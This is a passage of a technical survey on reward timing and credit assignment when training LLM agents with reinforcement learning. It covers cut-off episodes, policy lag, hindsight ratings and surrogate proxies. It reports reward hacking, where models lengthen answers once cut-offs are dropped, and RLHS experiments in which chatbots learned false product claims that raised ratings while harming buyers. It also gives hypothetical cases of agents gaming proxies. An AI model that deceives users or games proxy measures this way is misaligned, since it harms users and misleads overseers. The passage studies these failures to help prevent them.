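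Step-level credit clearly improves on GRPO, but the last three methods score close together on the larger model, where differences of about one point are smaller than the variation between runs. An optional step that spreads credit to neighboring actions raised HCAPO to 96.9% on ALFWorld with the 7B model. On seven sets of search questions, HCAPO's reported average with the 7B model is 48.3%, against 47.2% for GiGPO, but the seven scores listed for HCAPO average only 47.3%.

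Increasing the number of attempts per task from four to eight raised GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 71.9% to 87.5%. ECPO's better statistics helped less, adding 4.7 points with four attempts and 5.2 with eight. Both methods need attempts that return to the same state, which is common in a simulated kitchen but probably rare in a large software project.

If a program checks the result, its individual checks can show which actions mattered. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces each check, such as whether a flight is within budget, to the actions that changed or revealed the relevant fact. With this extra credit, a 1.5B-parameter model reached 91.0% on ALFWorld and 81.7% on WebShop.

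Methods that learn from successes have few to learn from at the start of training. In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 96.5% of the attempts sampled from the 1.5B model failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts were informative, for example because they made measurable progress. TRCA therefore scores each step against a checklist.

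A wrong final reward could do more damage under hindsight methods than under GRPO. If a customer-support agent's failure is recorded as a success, GRPO gives every action the same undeserved credit, while a hindsight method can give extra credit to the actions that best fit the false success, such as a message telling the customer that the problem is solved. Tests on ALFWorld and WebShop can't show this weakness, because a program scores every episode as soon as it ends.

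## Episodes that are cut off or finish too late for the batch

All the methods above need a final reward, and an episode that hits a time or token limit doesn't have one. The agent may have been one command away from a working fix, or repeating the same failed test for an hour. The training program must either assign the episode a reward or leave it out. Other episodes finish, but so late that the trainer discards them because the model is now a much newer version. Both problems occur mainly in long tasks, so how a developer handles them affects what kind of work the agent learns to do.

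### Deadlines and training limits

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard rule for a critic that learns by bootstrapping:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{after a true ending} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{after a cut-off} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the last reward, $s'$ is the state in which the episode stopped, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards, usually 1 in agent training. Suppose a coding agent runs out of tokens with half the tests passing, and the critic estimates a 60% chance of success from there. The rule sets the target at 0.6, while a program that treats the cut-off as an ending sets it at 0. If half the episodes that reach this state stop there and the other half go on to succeed 60% of the time, a critic trained with the second program learns a value of 0.3.

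Correct targets let an agent learn from episodes much shorter than the task. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot in 200-step episodes, bootstrapping at the cut-offs, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

The rule changes if the limit is part of the task, for example because a customer needs an answer within the hour. Unfinished work earns nothing more after a real deadline, so the target is $r$, and the agent also needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a jump earns 1 point but lands the player in a trap that loses 1 point per step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent without the remaining time as an input can't learn this plan, and the best it can do is never jump.

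Mistaking either kind of limit for the other causes problems. When Pardo and colleagues gave the hopping robot a real limit of 300 steps and let it observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the episode had continued. A coding agent could similarly learn to submit a hasty patch just before its token limit, even though the user would have been happy to wait.

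Most episode limits in agent training exist to save computation, so bootstrapping is usually the right choice in principle. But bootstrapping needs reliable value predictions, and GRPO has no critic to supply them, so developers who use GRPO have mostly chosen between cruder ways of handling cut-off episodes.

### One group, four treatments

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Three attempts succeed, two fail and three hit the limit. With more time, two of the three that hit the limit would have succeeded, so the true success rate is 5/8, or 0.625.

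The developer can score the cut-off attempts as failures or drop them, as if the group had only five members. A third option is to keep their zeros in the group's average but exclude their tokens from the loss, so that they affect the model only through the baseline. *Overlong filtering* can refer to either the second or the third option. The developer can also replace the missing reward with a critic's estimate. The table shows the GRPO advantages under each treatment, with a critic that gives each cut-off attempt a two-thirds chance of success.

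| Treatment | Group average | 3 successes | 2 failures | 2 cut-offs that would succeed | 1 cut-off that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes, if known | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Score as failures | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Drop | 0.6 | +0.82 | −1.22 | – | – |
| Keep in average, exclude from loss | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic's estimate | 0.625 | +0.96 | −1.61 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

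Scoring cut-offs as failures gives the two sound attempts an advantage of −0.77 when it should be +0.77. It also gives the attempts that finished successfully too much credit and penalizes the real failures too little. Excluding the cut-offs from the loss removes only the first of these errors.

Dropping the cut-off attempts looks accurate here because they would have succeeded about as often as the finished ones. If all three had been bound to fail, the true average would have been 0.375, the same as the average from scoring them as failures. In general, scoring cut-off attempts as failures is more accurate than dropping them if they would succeed less than half as often as the finished ones, which in this group means less than 30% of the time.

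The critic in the last row gets the average right but can't tell the two sound attempts from the hopeless one, so all three have almost no effect. A worse critic, trained on data that counted every cut-off as a failure, could do real harm because it would predict values near zero for long episodes and largely reproduce the result in the second row.

#### The incentive to finish

An advantage table shows the error in one update, but the treatments also differ in how strongly they push the agent to finish within the limit. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected reward, with cut-offs scored as zero, as a product $p\,a$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that finish and $a$ is the success rate among those. Training can raise this product by making finished attempts succeed more often or by making more attempts finish.

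The same notation covers the other treatments. Write $\nabla p$ and $\nabla a$ for the changes to the model that would raise $p$ and $a$ fastest. An excluded attempt contributes nothing to the update, so with a baseline $b$ the average update is $\nabla(pa) - b\,\nabla p$, leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The baseline is $a$ if the developer drops the cut-offs and $pa$ if their zeros stay in the average. This gives:

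| Treatment | Average update | Weight on finishing in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | $p\nabla a + a\nabla p$ | 0.6 |
| Keep in average, exclude from loss | $p\nabla a + (1-p)\,a\nabla p$ | 0.225 |
| Drop | $p\nabla a$ | 0 |

Dropping unfinished attempts removes all pressure to finish, so an agent can let its attempts grow longer without penalty, provided the ones that finish are good. Keeping the zeros for unfinished attempts in the average retains a fraction $1-p$ of that pressure, so the pressure is weak when few attempts hit the limit and grows as more do.

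With a critic, this pressure would depend on how the cut-off attempts would have ended. If they would succeed with probability $q$, replacing their rewards with $q$ gives finishing a weight of $a-q$. This weight is large when long attempts have little chance of succeeding. It is slightly negative in the example, where the cut-off attempts would have succeeded slightly more often than the rest. The other treatments handle a sound attempt and an endless loop the same way.

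### What developers found

The case for filtering comes mainly from *DAPO* (2025), a training method for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance and academic partners. Its developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a limit of 20,480 tokens per answer and found that penalizing cut-off answers could punish sound reasoning just for being long. Masking those answers in the loss made training much more stable and raised the score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%.

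That gain is probably more than test noise, though it comes from comparing single training runs. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 1.2 points when a model attempts each problem 32 times, as in DAPO's tests. DAPO later restored a gentler length penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at the limit, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. With this penalty, the score rose from 38% to 41%.

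#### At 8,000 tokens

He and colleagues compared three of the four treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. In their related main training run, about 40% of answers hit this limit at first. When they dropped cut-off answers, accuracy among finished answers rose, but the share of cut-offs also rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They call this a form of reward hacking, in which the model improves its score without doing what the developer wanted. The update $p\nabla a$ would allow this, since nothing in it discourages overrunning. They also suggest that the shrinking number of usable answers slowed learning. Keeping cut-offs in the average while excluding them from the loss gave results between those of the other two treatments, as the formulas predict.

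Scoring cut-offs as failures had the opposite effect. In the first 100 steps of the main run, accuracy among finished answers fell sharply, but overall accuracy rose because the model first learned to write shorter answers, so fewer hit the limit. The models from all three treatments still scored the same on AIME 2024 when He and colleagues tested them with 32K tokens, enough for most answers to finish. The model trained with cut-offs scored as failures also used far fewer tokens. In the main run, the average answer shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy, so He and colleagues kept the penalty.

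Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8K-token limit, which about 30% of its answers hit at first, but they saw a clear benefit from filtering. The share of cut-offs can't explain this disagreement, since filtering helped in the run where fewer answers hit the limit. Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues used fairly easy questions at this stage, which a stronger model mostly answered in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. An answer that overran 8K on such a question might well have turned out correct, so penalizing cut-offs would have been wrong more often. Neither team reports how many of its cut-off answers would have succeeded, which would show whether this explanation is right.

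#### At longer limits

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison as they raised the limit, starting both treatments from the same model at each stage. The advantage of filtering shrank at 16K and nearly disappeared at 24K. At 32K, scoring cut-offs as failures did better than filtering. The table shows accuracy after the 32K stage on two years of AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

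| Test | Filtered, tested at 32K | Failures, tested at 32K | Filtered, tested at 64K | Failures, tested at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The AIME differences are small. With 64 attempts per problem, Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 points between two models is only a little larger than its standard deviation of about 1. The penalized model scores higher in all eight comparisons, but they all involve the same two models, so they aren't independent. The gain of about 3 points on newer programming problems is more convincing. It remains at 64K, so the penalized model had not simply adapted to a 32K test.

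An 8K limit cuts off many ordinary solutions, while an answer still unfinished after 32K is more likely to have gone wrong. Penalizing cut-off answers is therefore less often a mistake at 32K, and it still encourages brevity.

#### Episodes with tools

In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to solve math problems with Python. Filtering out attempts that ran over the limit brought no benefit and increased the share of such attempts. Shang and colleagues suspect that many of them were repetitive, and that without a negative reward nothing discouraged the model from repeating itself. After they restored the penalty, the model recovered within a few steps when the share of cut-off attempts jumped.

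Their first limit was also 8K tokens, but the agent's answers averaged only about 1,000 tokens at the start and 4,000 later, and the share of cut-offs settled at around 10%. An attempt that reached the limit was therefore at least twice the average length. In He and colleagues' run, the starting model needed about 12,500 tokens for a typical answer, so the same limit was too short for much of its normal reasoning.

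*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the intermediate treatment for a web-research agent. Each attempt could take up to eight turns, and 10–15% reached a turn or token limit without an answer. These attempts received a reward of −0.2, compared with 0 for a well-formed wrong answer and up to 1.2 for a correct one. The −0.2 enters the group's average, but the attempt itself contributes nothing to the loss. By the formula above, this keeps only 10–15% of the incentive to finish that a direct penalty would provide.

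Filtering can also leave too little data. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, describes a run in which normal reasoning often exceeded the limit. A commonly recommended setting masked every cut-off attempt, which removed most of the batch, and learning stalled without any visible error. If six of eight attempts are removed and the remaining two each succeed half the time, both will have the same result, and therefore zero advantage, in half of all groups. With all eight attempts, this would happen in less than 1% of groups. Verma's solution was to raise the limit.

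#### When the ending is missing from the data

A model can learn to write overly long answers even when training uses no rewards. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns to match a stronger model's word choices on them. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) tests a method that saves computation by training only on the first 100 tokens of each answer. After 250 steps, the student's test answers had grown to about 20,000 tokens, and 57% of them hit the length limit. Training on complete answers instead led to test answers of about 10,000 tokens, with 20% hitting the limit and accuracy 6.6 points higher. The 100-token openings rarely included the end of an answer, so the student trained on them became worse at ending its answers.

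The paper's own method also cuts answers short, but it gives every position some chance of being included in training. It came within a point of full training and kept the share of cut-offs low. In any incomplete record, if long episodes have some known chance of reaching the data, a developer can give more weight to those that do. A fixed limit leaves no examples from beyond it to reweight.

Overlong filtering also removes endings, but less completely, because the model still trains on the endings of short attempts. This may partly explain why Shang et al. and He et al. both saw more overruns after removing cut-off attempts.

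The conflicting results thus seem to depend on how many attempts hit the limit, how many of those were sound, and whether anything else in training discourages long attempts. A developer can estimate how many were sound by letting a random sample of cut-off attempts continue. A sample of 200 would give their success rate to within about 7 percentage points, which is usually enough to tell whether it is less than half that of finished attempts.

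### Stopping hopeless episodes early

Some developers deliberately stop episodes they expect to fail. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this during PPO training. At each token, it measures how much less probable the chosen token was than the most probable one. It normalizes and smooths these gaps, and stops the episode once the result exceeds a multiple of the critic's value estimate. An episode with a higher value estimate can therefore deviate further from the most probable tokens before it is stopped. A stopped episode counts as a failure, with no bootstrapping.

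On a 7-billion-parameter math model, ESPO averaged 73.2% across three tests, compared with 71.2% for ordinary PPO, and used 22% fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, ESPO scored 46.3%, while stopping attempts at random just as often gave 42.4%, so ESPO's performance depended on which attempts it stopped.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ESPO will sometimes stop attempts that could have recovered. Suppose it wrongly stops 3% of all the attempts in a batch. How much this matters depends on how many attempts it stops in total. If it stops 30% of the batch, 10% of the stopped attempts were stopped wrongly, but if it stops only 10% of the batch, 30% of them were. Because the stopping rule reacts to unusual choices, it is most likely to penalize attempts that would have succeeded by an unusual route.

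The errors could also grow as the model improves. ESPO can adjust its threshold to keep the share of stopped attempts near a target. If that target were 20% and the model could solve 90% of its tasks, at least half of the stopped attempts would have succeeded. The critic would learn from those false failures and predict lower values for similar states, which would make the program stop there sooner.

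Developers can catch this by letting some attempts run to the end regardless of the prediction. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a model that predicts results from the first part of an episode and stops attempts at customer-service tasks once its confidence is high. In one configuration, four of the 16 attempts in each group must run to completion. If the developer picks these four at random, their results give an unbiased estimate of the success rate and show how often the early predictions are wrong. Four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate on one task precisely, but the 400 from 100 groups would give the average success rate to within about 5 percentage points.

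### Raising the limit in stages

A developer can also start with a short limit and raise it as the agent improves. He et al. compared a run with a 16K-token limit to one that started at 8K and switched to 16K after 540 steps. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, but the staged run saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps. The brief answers learned at 8K did no lasting harm, since answer length and accuracy started to rise immediately after the switch.

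Liu and colleagues found that the short 8K stage helped later training. It lowered their model's AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the model reached 56.7% after the next stage, at 16K. A model that skipped the 8K stage leveled off at 51.8%. They think the short limit taught the model to reason more compactly, which left room for harder problems later. Extending the 8K stage from 1,200 to 2,300 steps brought no further benefit after the 16K stage.

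Those limits apply to answers that take minutes, whereas agents in *KLong* reproduce the results of research papers, which can take around 12 hours. A typical training limit is two hours. When time runs out, a second language model grades whatever code exists against a detailed list of criteria, so every cut-off episode gets a score. Reinforcement learning with rising time limits added 6.7 points to KLong's average on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, bringing it to 62.6.

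A score at the cut-off still doesn't estimate the value of the finished work. Suppose one approach earns 30 points after two hours and 40 after twelve, while another starts with groundwork and earns 10 points after two hours and 70 after twelve. Training with a two-hour limit favors the first approach, just as the robot's deadline favored a final leap. Raising the limit corrects this only if the agent still tries the second approach often enough to discover that it now scores higher.

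### Short episodes arrive first

Even without a fixed limit, long episodes can be left out of a batch because of how training programs schedule their work. In *synchronous* training, the trainer waits for every episode in a batch before it updates the model, so a few long episodes keep everything else idle. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating episodes takes from 70% to over 90% of the time for each update. In *asynchronous* training, the trainer updates the model with whichever episodes have finished while others continue. This saves time, but some episodes then come from an older version of the model. An episode's *policy lag* is the number of versions by which it is out of date.

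The length of an episode usually depends on the difficulty of the task, so the order in which episodes finish is related to their results. Without that relation, the order would be harmless, as in the bandit theorems about independent delays. Suppose half of an agent's tasks take 10 minutes and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half take 100 minutes and succeed 40% of the time, for a true average of 60%. A company starts 100 episodes at once and replaces each one as it finishes. For the first 100 minutes, only short tasks finish, about 100 of them, and the recorded success rate is 80%.

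This bias fades if the trainer keeps every episode, because the long ones eventually arrive and the mix returns to half and half. The developer can avoid it by delaying the first update until long episodes start to arrive, then drawing batches at random from all finished episodes. But the bias returns whenever the system restarts and abandons unfinished work. If it restarted every hour, no 100-minute task would finish.

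#### Discarding old episodes

Discarding episodes with too much policy lag creates a permanent bias. In the same example, suppose the company produces a new version every 10 minutes and discards any episode that started more than five versions ago. The trainer then never receives a task that takes longer than about an hour. The recorded success rate stays at 80% however long training runs, and the agent learns nothing from the long tasks, which make up half its work and 91% of its computing time.

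Such a rule is in effect a time limit that applies only after the whole episode has run. Discarding the episode is the same as dropping a cut-off attempt, so it doesn't train the agent to finish sooner. The limit also becomes stricter when training gets faster. If new hardware cuts the time between versions from ten minutes to five, a lag of five versions is 25 minutes instead of 50.

GRPO can make the loss of data much more uneven across tasks, because the trainer needs a whole group of attempts to calculate an advantage. Suppose the trainer discards a group if any of its 16 attempts is too old. It would lose 15% of the groups for an easy task where each attempt has a 1% chance of being too old, and 81% for a hard task where the chance is 10%. Using only the first attempts to finish would save more groups, but it would select each group's shortest attempts, which may succeed more or less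 often than the rest.

An alternative is to use episodes in the order they started, so the trainer waits for the oldest unfinished episode before using any that started later. This removes the selection bias because no task type disappears, but short episodes have to wait for long ones, and nearly all the data becomes as old as the slowest episodes. In the example, a 10-minute episode could wait another 90 minutes, by which time it would be about ten versions old.

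KLong continues unfinished episodes in the next round of training. This also keeps its computers busy, because with a shared two-hour limit most episodes end at the same moment and then queue for the grading model. A continued episode can contain steps from several versions of the model, so dating the whole episode from its start exaggerates how outdated it is. If a 100-minute episode spans ten versions and the agent works at a steady pace, half of its steps come from the five most recent versions.

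PPO-style training can partly correct for old steps by comparing each token's probability under the current model with its probability when the agent wrote it. A full correction would multiply these ratios over the entire episode, but the product quickly becomes unusable. If each of 10,000 tokens has become 0.1% more probable, the product is about 22,000, and that one episode would dominate the batch. Training programs therefore compare tokens separately, which ignores the change in how likely the model is to reach that point in the episode. This uncorrected change is a reason to limit policy lag, even though a strict limit removes long tasks.

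Badly handled cut-offs may cause some of the damage that appears to come from old data. Pardo and colleagues reexamined a small maze task in which learning got worse as the program stored more past experience. The frequency of time-outs changes as an agent improves, so old records that mark time-outs as endings give misleading targets. Once the program bootstrapped at time-outs, it learned much faster, and the amount of stored experience made almost no difference. That agent used a simple table of values, and the result may not carry over to language models, but it suggests correcting the targets before discarding old episodes.

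It is hard to say how much completion order has distorted existing agents. Of the 80 methods for faster training that Gholipour and colleagues compare, only 12 are reported to both generate episodes faster and learn from fewer of them. A faster pipeline can still produce an agent that is worse at long tasks, and an average test score dominated by short tasks wouldn't show it.

A developer can detect the problem by recording every episode when it starts and later checking which ones reached the trainer. Suppose long tasks are 50% of the episodes started but only 20% of those used. Giving each long episode a weight of 2.5 and each short one a weight of 0.625 restores the original mix. This works only if the long episodes that reached the trainer resemble the ones that didn't. If they are just the quickest of the long episodes, the weights amplify the remaining bias. Keeping a random share of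 the late episodes, no matter how late they are, would give a fairer sample.

The same filter can also remove late labels from episodes that finished on time. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, a limit of five versions would exclude any result that took more than about a day to arrive. If users accept good edits within minutes but report bugs days later, the trainer would keep the successes and discard most of the failures.

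## Rating work before its consequences are known

A developer can avoid waiting for late results by having someone rate the agent's work as soon as it is finished. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences, relies mostly on such ratings. They arrive on time but don't measure the outcome. A customer who gives a bug fix five stars on day one is partly predicting that the double charges won't return on day 30. That prediction rests largely on the agent's account of the fix, so training can raise the ratings by improving the account instead of the fix.

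### The forecast inside a rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation with an assistant. Let $s$ be the state of the world, for example whether a television has 8K resolution, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is the benefit the user can expect from what they do next. The *foresight value* averages this benefit over the user's own beliefs, $b(z)$. The *hindsight value* averages it over the predictions $P$ of a world model, a program that simulates what happens next:

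$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

The assistant's words affect $z$, and therefore the user's decision, in both formulas. They also affect the probabilities used to judge that decision, but only in the first formula.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth +1, and buying one that lacks it is worth −1. The assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer is 90% convinced, so buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the assistant answered honestly, the customer would buy nothing, which is worth 0, so training on foresight values favors the lie. A world model with access to the specifications gives the purchase a hindsight value of −1, however persuasive the assistant was.

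This works only if the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant said. If the world model's prompt included the conversation, the simulated outcome might reflect the false claim that the customer believed, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out. Their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), simulates the user's decision and its result, and asks for a rating only after showing the rater that result.

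### Satisfied customers with the wrong purchase

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on chatbots that advise people on products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot has a table of three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a course's certificate. The user needs one particular feature and has to ask the chatbot about it.

A purchase without the required feature has a utility of −1. The utility of a suitable purchase is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so an item that costs twice as much as necessary scores 0.5. Buying nothing scores 0.

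The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the world model. Each task had 10,000 comparisons between two conversations for training and 1,000 for validation, plus 1,200 test cases. The team trained some chatbots with PPO and others with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Under *partial hindsight*, the rater saw only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement. Under *oracle hindsight*, the rater saw everything.

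With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. The table shows the final results for the Llama-2-7B shopping chatbot, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training signal | Rating, PPO | Utility, PPO | Rating, DPO | Utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

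A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. On average they would have done better to buy nothing, yet their ratings averaged about 4.9 out of 5. For the restaurant and course chatbots, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

A study with 200 people tested whether human customers would be misled too. Half used a shopping chatbot trained with DPO on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The *regret rate* is how often people regretted their decision and is unrelated to regret in bandit theory.

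| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, well within the standard error of about 0.14. A company comparing the chatbots by this score would have found no difference. The participants were not spending their own money and were told which feature to look for, so the exact rates may differ in real shopping.

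### What the simulation can get wrong

Keeping the world model separate from the conversation stops the assistant from raising its score by changing the world model's estimates, but those estimates can still be wrong. In the television example, suppose the world model wrongly gives a 70% chance that the set has 8K resolution. Buying it then has a hindsight value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training again favors the false claim. Liang and colleagues correctly argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, but the assistant can still learn to steer users toward whatever the world model overrates.

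In a further test, the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, simulated the outcomes, and PPO still reached a utility of 0.12, against 0.18 with the larger simulator. But predicting whether a listed television has a listed feature is easy. A simulator for the billing fix would have to predict how unfamiliar software behaves at the end of the month, and nobody has shown that its errors would be as harmless.

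Partial hindsight also can't reveal a better option that the user never heard about. In one test case, two dishwashers, priced at $950 and $770, had the required adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it, found that it had the right racks and had no reason to complain, although the utility was only 0.81.

Liang and colleagues prove that simulating further ahead brings the rater's preferences closer to those of someone who saw every consequence. The largest possible error shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of simulated steps and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If users discount the future by 1% a day, a 30-day simulation can miss up to 73% of the total possible difference in value, and a 300-day simulation up to 5%. The proof does not cover errors caused by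 an inaccurate simulation.

The training data came from simulated raters. In a separate check, the large model's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, which is encouraging but compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%. The chatbots were also small by current standards. A more capable model trained on immediate ratings might be more honest, or it might mislead people in ways that are harder to notice.

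### Early proxies for late outcomes

Economists and medical researchers have long used early measurements in place of late outcomes, such as tumor size in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, which first appeared as a 2019 working paper, combine several such proxies into one prediction. The method needs two sets of data. Historical cases show how the proxies $S$ and known background facts $X$ relate to the final outcome $Y$, which gives the index

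$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x].$$

A new experiment then compares two treatments but records only the proxies. The analyst computes the index for every case and subtracts one group's average index from the other's.

The result is correct under three conditions. First, assignment to the groups must be random, or at least random among cases with the same background. Second, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the proxies, so that once $S$ and $X$ are known, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict $Y$ (the *surrogacy* condition). Third, the relationship between proxies and outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the historical data.

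Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training program in Riverside, California, using data from three other places as the historical cases. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The effect in the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so extrapolating it to nine years would have nearly doubled the estimate. An index based on employment, earnings and welfare receipt in those six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data, the estimate was 1.1 points, so the index needs enough early data to be accurate.

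An agent can raise the index without succeeding more often. Suppose that in past support tickets, half of all customers said thanks, and the fix worked in 90% of those cases and 50% of the others. A new agent writes warmer closing messages, which raises the share of customers who say thanks to 80% but doesn't improve the fixes. The index rises from 70% to 82%, while the true success rate stays at 70%.

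The data used for the index can't reveal this error because they never record the new treatment and the final outcome together. Adding proxies can reduce the error. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait ad, which draws clicks from people with no interest in the product. Time spent on the seller's website would help distinguish those clicks from real interest.

#### Evidence from online platforms

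Early results are usually a good guide to whether a change to an online service helps or hurts. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) finds that in 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, and concludes that being able to run more tests outweighs the lost reliability.

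The exceptions often involve quality. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking of posts for a random group of users, their activity was higher by most measures after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that raises total engagement but leads more people to cancel, because it greatly increases engagement among loyal users and slightly reduces it among those about to leave.

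The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the same measure taken earlier. For a support agent, this would mean using whether a ticket is still closed after three days to predict whether it will stay closed for 30. That is probably safer than relying on the customer's opinion on day one.

### Updating the forecast as results arrive

A developer can use both an early proxy and the final outcome. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) does this to recommend new podcasts on Spotify. The reward is the number of days on which a user listens to a show in the 59 days after discovering it, so each day reveals another part of the reward before the total is known.

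The method learns from 200 older shows how activity on different days is related. When the first $\ell$ days of a new listener's activity $z$ come in, it updates the forecast $\mu$ for all 59 days:

$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{:,:\ell}\left(\Sigma_{:\ell,:\ell}+V_{:\ell,:\ell}\right)^{-1}(z_{:\ell}-\mu_{:\ell}).$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the days vary together across shows, and $V$ describes the variation between listeners of the same show. An unexpectedly active first week raises the forecast for later weeks if older shows with more active first weeks also had more active later weeks, and raises it less if individual listeners vary a lot. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variance in the shows' average rewards, and a month explained 95%.

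To choose a show, the algorithm draws a random value from each show's forecast distribution and picks the highest, a method called *Thompson sampling*. Shows with uncertain forecasts can therefore still be chosen. McDonald and colleagues tested the algorithm on records from 200 newer shows over 180 simulated days. An algorithm that waited for complete rewards had to choose without feedback for the first 60 days. Another, which used only whether the user returned the day after discovering the show, did about as well as the new method for a month. It then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that did well on day two but not over two months.

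The early signals here are parts of the reward, so each new day of data helps correct the forecast. After all 59 days, the reward for that listener is fully known. A satisfaction rating is not part of the reward in this way, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would never correct its errors.

### When training optimizes the proxy

Researchers use the surrogate index to compare a few treatments designed in advance, whereas training keeps changing an agent toward whatever scores higher, which makes the surrogacy condition much more likely to fail. Liang and colleagues' human study shows a clear violation if we treat the immediate rating as the proxy and utility as the outcome. The two chatbots had nearly the same average rating, but their utilities differed by 0.59. An index that converted ratings into expected utility at a fixed rate would have predicted almost no difference.

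This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a rating is the sum of two independent parts, the quality of the work and the impression its presentation makes. The share of a rating difference that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If past agents had a standard deviation of 1 in quality and 0.5 in presentation, this share was 80%. A model in training may produce a much wider range of tones and claims. If the standard deviation of presentation rises to 2 and that of quality stays at 1, the share falls to 20%, but an index fitted to the old agents still uses 80%.

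In this example, selecting for higher ratings improves quality, but much less than expected. The shopping chatbots instead got worse because the false claims that raised their ratings also caused the bad purchases. PPO, which keeps generating new answers and pushing up their predicted ratings, ended with lower utility than DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

An early measurement of the outcome itself is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. Sigerson and colleagues describe a team that knows engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If the team sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement rises but no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before. An agent could similarly exploit the three-day ticket measure by learning fixes that last only four days.

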